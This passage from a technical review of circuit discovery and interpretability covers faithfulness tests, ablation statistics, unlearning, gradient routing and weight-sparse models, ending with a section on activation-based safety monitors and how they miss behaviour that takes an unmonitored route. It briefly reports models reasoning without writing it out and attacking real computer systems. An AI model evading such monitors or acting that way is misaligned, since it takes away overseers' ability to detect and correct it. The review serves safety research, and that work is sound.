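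- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge matters more than the edges of a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
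| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test when the data show no clear departure from the ideal, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

The circuits that failed are far from random. Shi and colleagues compared each one with 100 random circuits and passed it if it was more faithful than at least 96 of them. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the size of the full model. These two circuits contain important edges, but they also include unnecessary ones. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

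Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. This evidence is weaker when the ablation uses values from corrupted prompts. For IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the entire model's activations with these values did less damage than replacing only the circuit's, an anomaly that disappeared with zero ablation. This is probably because replacing everything runs the model normally on the corrupted prompt, while replacing one part mixes activations from two prompts.

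### How many random groups to use

The formula for $p$ also applies to matched random controls. Xu's tests of head clusters and Wang's test of the copying community in GPT-2 small each used five random groups, so neither could have produced a $p$-value below 1/6. An analyst who tests all 12 groups in a partition should require $p < 0.05/12$, which takes at least 240 random groups for each group tested.

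Huang chose the five most important heads for copying on 100 prompts, then measured their effects on another 100. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind matched the chosen five ($p = 0.001$), so these heads matter for copying. But Huang ablated one head at a time and averaged the results, which doesn't show that the five work together. To test a group, researchers have to ablate all its heads at once.

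Random groups are also easy to beat if few components matter for the task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared heads chosen for the Greater-Than task with random heads from the same layers and with heads that perform other known jobs, such as induction. The second comparison is harder because those heads are known to do something.

### Activations from other inputs

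Some groups beat random controls without carrying any information about the answer, like the 12 neurons whose values barely changed between questions about different capital cities. Step 5 therefore uses an interchange intervention, which replaces the group's activations with those from a prompt that has a different answer. If the group carries information about the answer, the model should then give the other prompt's answer.

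It can also settle cases that ablation can't, such as when either of two paths is enough for the answer. In a version of this case from Méloux and colleagues, two units $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ are all faithful under zero ablation, but they make different predictions when $X = 0$ and an experimenter gives one unit the value it would have had for $X = 1$:

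| Intervention, with $X=0$ | Full model | $\{A\}$ | $\{B\}$ | $\{A,B\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only $\{A,B\}$ matches the model every time. But in a language model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. Méloux and colleagues add that when one explanation scores high, an incompatible one may score just as high.

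### A double dissociation with invented numbers

A group can pass all of these tests on one task because it matters for every task. In this invented example, a model is right 90% of the time on both copying and addition, and ablating two groups lowers its accuracy as follows:

| Ablated group | Loss on copying | Loss on addition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 points | 5 points |
| B | 4 points | 40 points |

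The interaction measures how much the difference between the tasks depends on which group is missing:

$$I = (50 - 5) - (4 - 40) = 81$$

If copying is more fragile than addition, so that every ablation hurts it more, the subtraction cancels that difference. It also cancels any difference that arises because A matters more than B on both tasks.

Now suppose that the researchers had found a generally important group, G, instead of A:

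| Ablated group | Loss on copying | Loss on addition |
|---|---|---|
| G | 50 points | 45 points |
| B | 4 points | 40 points |

On copying alone, G looks as good as A. The interaction falls to $(50-45)-(4-40) = 41$ but is still large because B is specific to addition. Researchers should therefore check all four effects. A double dissociation requires each group to damage its own task more than the other group does. A and B meet this condition, but G damages addition more than B does, so G and B fail it.

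Li and Subramani use a specificity gap (own-circuit damage minus other-circuit damage) that reveals the failure. The gaps are 46 and 35 points for A and B, but 46 and −5 for G and B. With two tasks, the average gap is half the interaction, so reporting only the average could hide the negative value.

Checking the individual effects also guards against mistaking effects that multiply for specificity. If one group is twice as important as another and one task is three times as fragile as the other, the losses could be 6 and 2 points for the first group and 3 and 1 for the second. The interaction is 2, although neither group is specific to either task. The losses are larger for the first group on both tasks, so this is not a double dissociation.

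To learn whether an interaction of 81 could arise by chance, researchers can calculate the interaction for many pairs of random groups with the same sizes and layers. They should choose the groups being tested on one set of data and measure their interaction on another, as *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity* did for two brain networks.

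### Dissociations in real networks

*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) ablated the units of a small network one at a time and measured its errors in repeating real and made-up words. Ablating unit 49 raised the error rate to as much as 80% for both, so the unit was generally important. If only real words had been tested, it could have looked specialised for them. Overall, the ablations tended to hurt made-up words somewhat more, which is a single dissociation. No units showed the reverse pattern clearly enough for a double dissociation.

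Huang also did not clearly show that five copying heads were specific to copying. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27 on average, two thirds as much as for copying. Comparing this difference of 0.139 with the difference for random heads gave $p = 0.078$. A larger test, fixed in advance, gave $p = 0.274$. The same procedure did find specificity in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, with $p = 0.001$.

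Arithmetic was a poor control task because GPT-2 small got none of the sums right. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so Huang used log-probabilities. But a change in the log-probability of an answer the model never gives may have little to do with arithmetic. A better control is a task the model can do. Accuracy can also hide damage when a model is nearly always right, since an ablation may make it less confident without changing its answers.

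Even a clear double dissociation does not prove that there are two modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites work from 1993 in which Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits in a neural network without separate modules. In a hypothetical set of ten neurons, neuron $i$ might contribute $i$ units to one task and $11-i$ to another. Ablating neurons 8, 9 and 10 would remove 27 of the 55 units from the first task and only 6 from the second, and ablating neurons 1, 2 and 3 would do the opposite. But testing the neurons in the middle would show that the contributions change gradually from one neuron to the next, with no boundary between two groups.

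### Every subset of 14 heads

Searching for alternative groups is usually the hardest step because there are so many candidates. He and colleagues made an exhaustive search possible by asking a narrow question about the IOI task. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and therefore in the answer. For one prompt in each pair, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model now gives the other prompt's answer a higher probability than the original answer.

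They picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They did this for GPT-2 small and for five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their training seed:

| | GPT-2 small | Five models from different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the best single head | 7% | 29–48% |
| Best pair | 47% | 90.5–97.5% |
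| Best three heads | 90.5% | 99.0–99.9% |
| Heads needed for more than 90% | 3 | 2 |

In each model, exactly one set of the smallest size passed the 90% threshold. This result is much less ambiguous than the nearly disjoint IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found, but the claim is also much narrower, because all the other heads and MLP blocks keep working and the set only has to carry the information about which name is repeated. The three heads in GPT-2 small are among those that Wang and colleagues had already found to keep attention off the repeated name.

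The uniqueness result also has limits. He and colleagues checked all 10,296 pairs of heads in each of the five seed models. But for GPT-2 small, they checked only the 364 sets of three within the chosen 14 heads, out of 487,344 in the whole model. A pool chosen by individual effects can miss backup heads, which may do nothing until other heads are ablated. Even if the smallest set is unique, a larger, disjoint set may also work.

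The required number of heads also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 95% instead of 90%, GPT-2 small needs four heads and two of the seed models need three.

### What a finite number of experiments can certify

Testing 2,048 pairs of prompts gives exact results for those pairs but only an estimate for all others. He and colleagues therefore calculated how many interventions it takes to establish a claim with a given risk of error. Suppose the claim is that a set of heads succeeds more than a share $\tau$ of the time, and its true success rate is $\mu$. If the chance of asserting a false claim may be at most $\alpha$, the expected number of interventions is at least

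$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}}$$

The denominator is the KL divergence between the true success rate and the threshold. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.9$, testing a set that succeeds 97.5% of the time takes at least 69 interventions, while testing one that succeeds 90.5% of the time takes about 20,000. Real tests require several times more because the experimenter has to find out which set is best. The median number of interventions was 391 for the seed model whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and 93,916 for GPT-2 small.

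He and colleagues then audited seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks. They registered each claim, its candidate sets and its expected cost before the first test. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and 89% of the costs fell within the predicted range.

All of these claims had the form "some set of at most $k$ heads is enough", which a single example can establish. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. Testing every single head in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. Together, the two results can give the exact number of heads required. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needs exactly two heads to recall a country's capital, while the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions need exactly three.

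The certificates establish only that these sets of heads can reliably change an answer. He and colleagues did not test whether each set is specific to one task or whether its heads are more tightly connected to each other than to the rest of the model.

### Repeating the search and the training

If a group is a real module, different discovery runs on the same model should find mostly the same group. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs with different seeds and prompts gave circuits that overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0.

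A group can be real in one model and absent from models trained from other seeds. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) trained a small transformer from six seeds and found a different set of heads each time, in the first layer for one seed and in much later layers for another. Ablating each set nearly destroyed the behaviour, while ablating matched random heads had almost no effect.

The IOI results are more regular. In all five seed models, the smallest set combines one head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, although the specific heads differ. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so layers are the better comparison. But in one of these models, the number of heads needed for 95% success went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while task accuracy stayed above 97%.

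### Models with planted circuits

All of these tests have error rates of their own, and measuring them requires models whose circuits researchers already know. Tracr provides such models, but most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained transformer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits:

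1. Assign each part of the known circuit to a component of the transformer.
2. Replace one part's value with its value on another input, in both the circuit and the transformer, and train the transformer to give the same output as the circuit.
3. Do the same to components with no assigned part, and penalise any change in the output.

The third step matters because without it the unassigned components often took over some of the computation.

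Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on 16 of these models. ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the planted edges about equally well, and ACDC beat ordinary EAP and two kinds of learned mask. The difference between ACDC and learned masks was clearer than in earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand, where the two had seemed about equally good.

There is some evidence that the results carry over to ordinary models. The planted models' weights are distributed much like those of normally trained models, and ACDC's choices affect planted models more like normally trained ones than they affect Tracr models. But the planted circuits are unusually easy to separate from the rest of the network, because each model performs only one task and the third training step removes the influence of everything outside the circuit. The planted models also largely lack backup heads and components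 shared between tasks, which cause much of the ambiguity in language models.

A method that fails on these simple models may still work on large ones, though Gupta and colleagues argue otherwise. In their tests, ordinary EAP did badly, possibly because training to perfect agreement left the models with very small gradients. On the planted IOI model in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, EAP did well, and exact patching of single edges did worse than chance. A ranking of methods may therefore not carry over even from one planted model to another.

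Planted models would be a better test if they included known difficulties, such as two redundant paths or a component that serves several tasks. Researchers could then run all eight steps on groups they know are not modules and count how many pass.

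## What safety interventions need from a circuit

Few published circuits would pass all eight tests, but many uses don't require a circuit to pass them all. An engineer may want to monitor a group of components, remove it, edit it or describe it to an auditor. Each use depends on a different property, so a group can be good enough for one use but not another.

### Four uses of the same head

Suppose a discovery method returns only head A in the small model where heads A and B copy the same signal and either alone can trigger a behaviour.

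- **Monitoring works.** A is active whenever the behaviour occurs, so an alarm attached to A catches every case.
- **Removal fails.** B still triggers the behaviour after the engineer ablates A.
- **Steering works in one direction.** Forcing A on triggers the behaviour, but forcing A off doesn't prevent it.
- **Explanation fails.** A second analyst whose program visits the heads in another order will report B.

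A method that returned both heads would solve the removal problem, unless the heads also did something useful, such as translation. Ablating them would then damage translation, and the alarm would go off whenever the model translated.

| Use | What the group must do | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Stay informative on new inputs | Any causal effect on the behaviour |
| Removing a capability | Cover every route to it, including backups | To be the smallest such group |
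| Editing or steering | Change the target with few side effects | To be where the model normally does the computation |
| Explaining to an auditor | Be a result that a second analyst also reaches | To be easy to remove or edit |

Monitoring needs high specificity because the behaviours that worry safety teams are rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 responses, and a monitor catches 95% of cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other responses. In a million responses, it will catch 95 of the 100 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

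A monitor can also fail on new inputs. If the model uses A in 90% of test cases but in only half of cases after deployment, and B in the rest, a monitor on A alone will miss half of the deployment cases. Steering can fail in the same way. A circuit found on one sentence template seemed to push GPT-2 towards the wrong verbs on another.

The Annex IV study directly tested the requirement for explanations and found that two analysts using different settings would have disagreed almost three times out of four.

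### Editing a fact somewhere else

Early editing methods relied on the idea that engineers should find where a model stores a fact before changing it. ROME, from 2022, changes a fact by adjusting the weights of one MLP layer, chosen by causal tracing. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise on the words "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original output of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

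Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this predicts where editing works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, knew. They then used ROME to replace each answer with a false one at nine different layers. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer, the score of an edit is

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

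At ROME's usual layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures exaggerate the point somewhat, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much of it unexplained. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

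They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Editing a fact therefore doesn't require finding the components that normally recall it, and a successful edit is poor evidence that researchers have found them, although many studies had used edits to confirm their localisation results.

### Removing a fact at its source

A model edited to give a new answer may still contain the old one. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) argued that localisation had seemed useless for editing partly because researchers were locating the wrong mechanism. Earlier work had found that models recall facts in two stages. Some MLP layers look up information about the subject and write it into the residual stream. Later components extract the part relevant to the question and turn it into an answer.

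Causal tracing, ACDC and attribution patching all rank components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues expected such methods to favour the extraction stage. Changing that stage blocks one way of retrieving the fact, but the model can still retrieve it in other ways.

To find the lookup stage for facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read each athlete's sport from the activations at every layer, then chose the MLP layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. This method doesn't work for facts with many possible answers, so for those they first identified the extraction components, then looked for MLP layers that affected the answer through those components.

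The main experiment used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the selected components until the model gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, while also training it to keep other facts. They matched the number of trainable parameters across the lookup layers, the components chosen by output effects, and random components.

The methods differed most when the question format changed. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer over 40% more often than models edited elsewhere. Retraining on half of the altered facts restored up to 63% of the other half when causal tracing had chosen the components to edit, compared with about 20% when the edits were to the lookup layers. After some edits to components chosen by their effect on the output, classifiers could still identify the original sport from the early layers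 with almost 100% accuracy.

That last result shows how much monitoring and removal can differ. The same early layers would have been a good place to monitor for knowledge that the model no longer revealed when asked directly, so the edit should not have left them untouched.

The evidence for durability is narrower than the headline numbers imply, because the retraining test separated the methods on only one task. When the goal was to change the sport of every basketball player, for example, the facts were too easy to relearn, and on a more varied set of facts, retraining could not reverse any method's edits. Most choices of components also did about equally well at changing the sport of every athlete in a given sport.

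The two studies are compatible. Hase and colleagues measured whether a model gives the new answer, which edits in many places can achieve. Guo and colleagues also measured whether the old answer survives, which did depend on the edit's location. Most circuit-discovery methods score components by their effect on the output, so even a perfectly faithful circuit may consist largely of extraction components and be a poor target for removal. The lookup layers are a better target, but they are whole MLP layers that surely do much else, so they are not a module.

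### Models with known storage sites

Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that found the same problem in unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Targeting the weights that localisation methods selected did not explain whether unlearning succeeded. This could mean that location is unimportant or that the methods find the wrong location, and nobody could tell which because the knowledge's true location was unknown.

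In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models with 1 and 7 billion parameters that store certain facts in known weights. They took 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset of made-up personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities, and divided them into six groups. For each group they picked a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. They then trained the models further, letting text about a group change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. An unlearning method has to erase the facts about three groups and keep those about the other three.

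The three groups occupy 15% of the eligible weights, so if a method changed weights at random, about 15% of those it changed would be the right ones. Boglioni and colleagues found that the leading methods suppressed the facts in the model's answers but targeted the right weights with no more than trivial precision, and that the facts could resurface. A simple method that was given the right weights erased the facts much more thoroughly.

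So location does matter for removal, but the right location here was a random scattering of individual weights across most of the model. There is no reason to expect such weights to be tightly connected, or to expect community detection to find them. Knowledge that a model learns naturally may be harder to erase than these facts, even if we know exactly where it is stored, because the training here forced each fact into a fixed 5% of the weights.

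### Training a module into the model

If modules are hard to find in a finished model, developers could instead create them during training. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which examples change which parts. For an activation $a$ and a mask $m$ that depends on the example, they replace $a$ with

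$$m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient backwards. The model's output doesn't change. But where $m = 0$, the example can't teach the weights behind that activation anything.

The removal method adds extra neurons to some layers, routes the unwanted material to them during training, and deletes them afterwards. In a test on a model with 28 million parameters, the unwanted material was children's stories that mention trees or forests. When only some of these stories were labelled, the method removed more than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data. When all of them were labelled, leaving them out made the removal more durable. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the effect grew as it covered more data.

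Cloud and colleagues attribute this advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the routed neurons are useful for a topic, they also become active on unlabelled text about it. They reduce the model's errors there, so training pushes other neurons less towards learning the same thing. In one model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. That dimension also came to favour words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", and adding a number to its value steered the model towards writing about California.

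Their largest test concerned virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 related tokens to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers and then deleted the neurons:

| Text | Rise in loss after deletion | Rise after repair and brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-biology benchmark | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deleting these neurons alone damaged the model's performance on ordinary text more than on biology, so they were not specific to virology. The greater damage to biology appeared only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary text for 32 steps and then retrained it on two examples from the biology set. A group like this may be suitable for permanent removal, when there is time to repair the model afterward, but it would be poorly suited to turning a capability off during use.

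Gradient routing can separate behaviours as well as knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts. The reward could distinguish diamonds from ghosts in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which ones. With ordinary training, the agent avoided ghosts only in those episodes. With gradient routing, the two behaviours developed in separate modules, so the researchers could use the diamond module alone. Gradient routing with labels for 5% of squares performed as well as the other methods did with labels for 30%.

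### Keeping the rest of the model independent

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with a method called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. (This is a separate study from the one on neuron communities.) They reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for the knowledge they want to remove, in this case biology. During training on Wikipedia, they treat the text in three ways:

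1. On articles labelled as biology, the model runs normally, but only the reserved weights change.
2. On a random 10% of the other articles, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
3. On the remaining articles, all the weights change as usual.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Their treatment of biology articles helps this step remove the knowledge, because it keeps other routes to that knowledge from forming. They also train on some articles without the reserved weights to limit side effects. With a circuit found after training, researchers could only hope that removing it would eliminate the knowledge without side effects.

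Some knowledge still leaks out when labels are missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

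They then measured how much fine-tuning it took to bring a Wikipedia model with 254 million parameters back to the original performance on biology. They compared SGTM with filtering the training data and with RMU, which unlearns after training by disrupting the model's internal representations of a topic:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
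| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

SGTM is therefore about as durable as never showing the model the articles. For the same loss of biology knowledge, the model lost less knowledge of other subjects, including medicine and chemistry, than it did with filtering. SGTM also produces two models from one training run, one with the biology knowledge and one without. It needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

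Biology made up 3.7% of the training text, probably far more than a dangerous topic would. Shilov and colleagues also measured prediction loss, not whether the model could help with a dangerous task. They expect that people could still supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as with filtered models.

### Fewer side effects from separable knowledge

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) used SGTM to test whether separable knowledge is easier to remove cleanly, an assumption behind much of the interest in modules. They trained six versions of the same Wikipedia model, applying SGTM during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The longer they applied SGTM, the more the model's final-layer activations on biology articles differed from those on other articles. They then ran three standard unlearning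 methods, none of which had information about where the biology was, instead of deleting the reserved weights.

When the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, the damage to other knowledge in the models with at least 60% SGTM was about a quarter of that in the ordinary model for two of the methods. For the third, it was lower by a factor of only 1.3, which was within the margin of error.

This is the clearest evidence so far that modularity itself makes an intervention safer, because the text and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models. With RMU, however, the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the most separated ones, although its biology was much less separate by their measures. RMU also did very little damage to begin with, so a fourfold reduction matters less.

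An engineer can thus benefit from a separation without knowing where it is. Finding the exact components behind a capability doesn't help much if the same components also serve everything else, as Li and Subramani found for many circuits of heads and MLP blocks.

### Models with few connections

SGTM requires developers to know in advance which capability they want to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make every circuit in a model easier to isolate. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can interact with only a few others.

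They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they learned a mask that kept the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 and replaced each part of the model outside it with that part's average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance. The circuit alone was enough to preserve the behaviour, and deleting it while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged the behaviour.

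A circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges determines whether a model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string. This explanation is about as complete as circuit explanations get, but removing the circuit could still have side effects, because its four main components have 41 edges in total and 32 of them lead to other parts of the model.

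Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a "bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A prediction like this could be more useful to an auditor than a diagram, because a second analyst can check it without finding the same circuit.

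For monitoring, a component has to mean the same thing outside the task researchers used to find it. When Gao and colleagues checked the quotation-mark circuit on the full range of training text, only some of its nodes kept a single meaning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

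The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

Gao and colleagues propose using sparse models as guides to ordinary dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit, meant to make a line of code end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary, but they show another way to steer a model without finding a module in it. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but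 important subjects, such as deception.

### Monitoring without a complete mechanism

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described its turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

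Anthropic wants monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, in large part because supervising models by reading what they write is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites a similar concern about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The team also investigates misbehaviour after the fact, such as attacks by models on real computer systems, and needs to know what information influenced the model's decision.

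Neither job requires a circuit with correct boundaries. A monitor needs a signal that is present when the behaviour occurs and absent otherwise, and engineers can test for this without knowing which components produce the signal. Lindsey describes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

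It is harder to predict when a monitor will fail without knowing the mechanism behind the behaviour it detects. An engineer who knows that a model can produce the behaviour by two routes can monitor both. Without that knowledge, the engineer may rely on a signal that worked in past tests and discover the second route only when the monitor misses a case. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and a monitor's good test score can create that confidence as easily as a circuit diagram can.

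Trained-in modules might offer a compromise. Cloud and colleagues suggest treating strong activity in a routed module as a sign that the model is using the corresponding capability. Absorption should help, because the module would also respond to relevant text that nobody had labelled. But a module that works well for removing a capability could still be poor at detecting its use. The virology neurons clearly contributed to ordinary text too, so they might be active much of the time.
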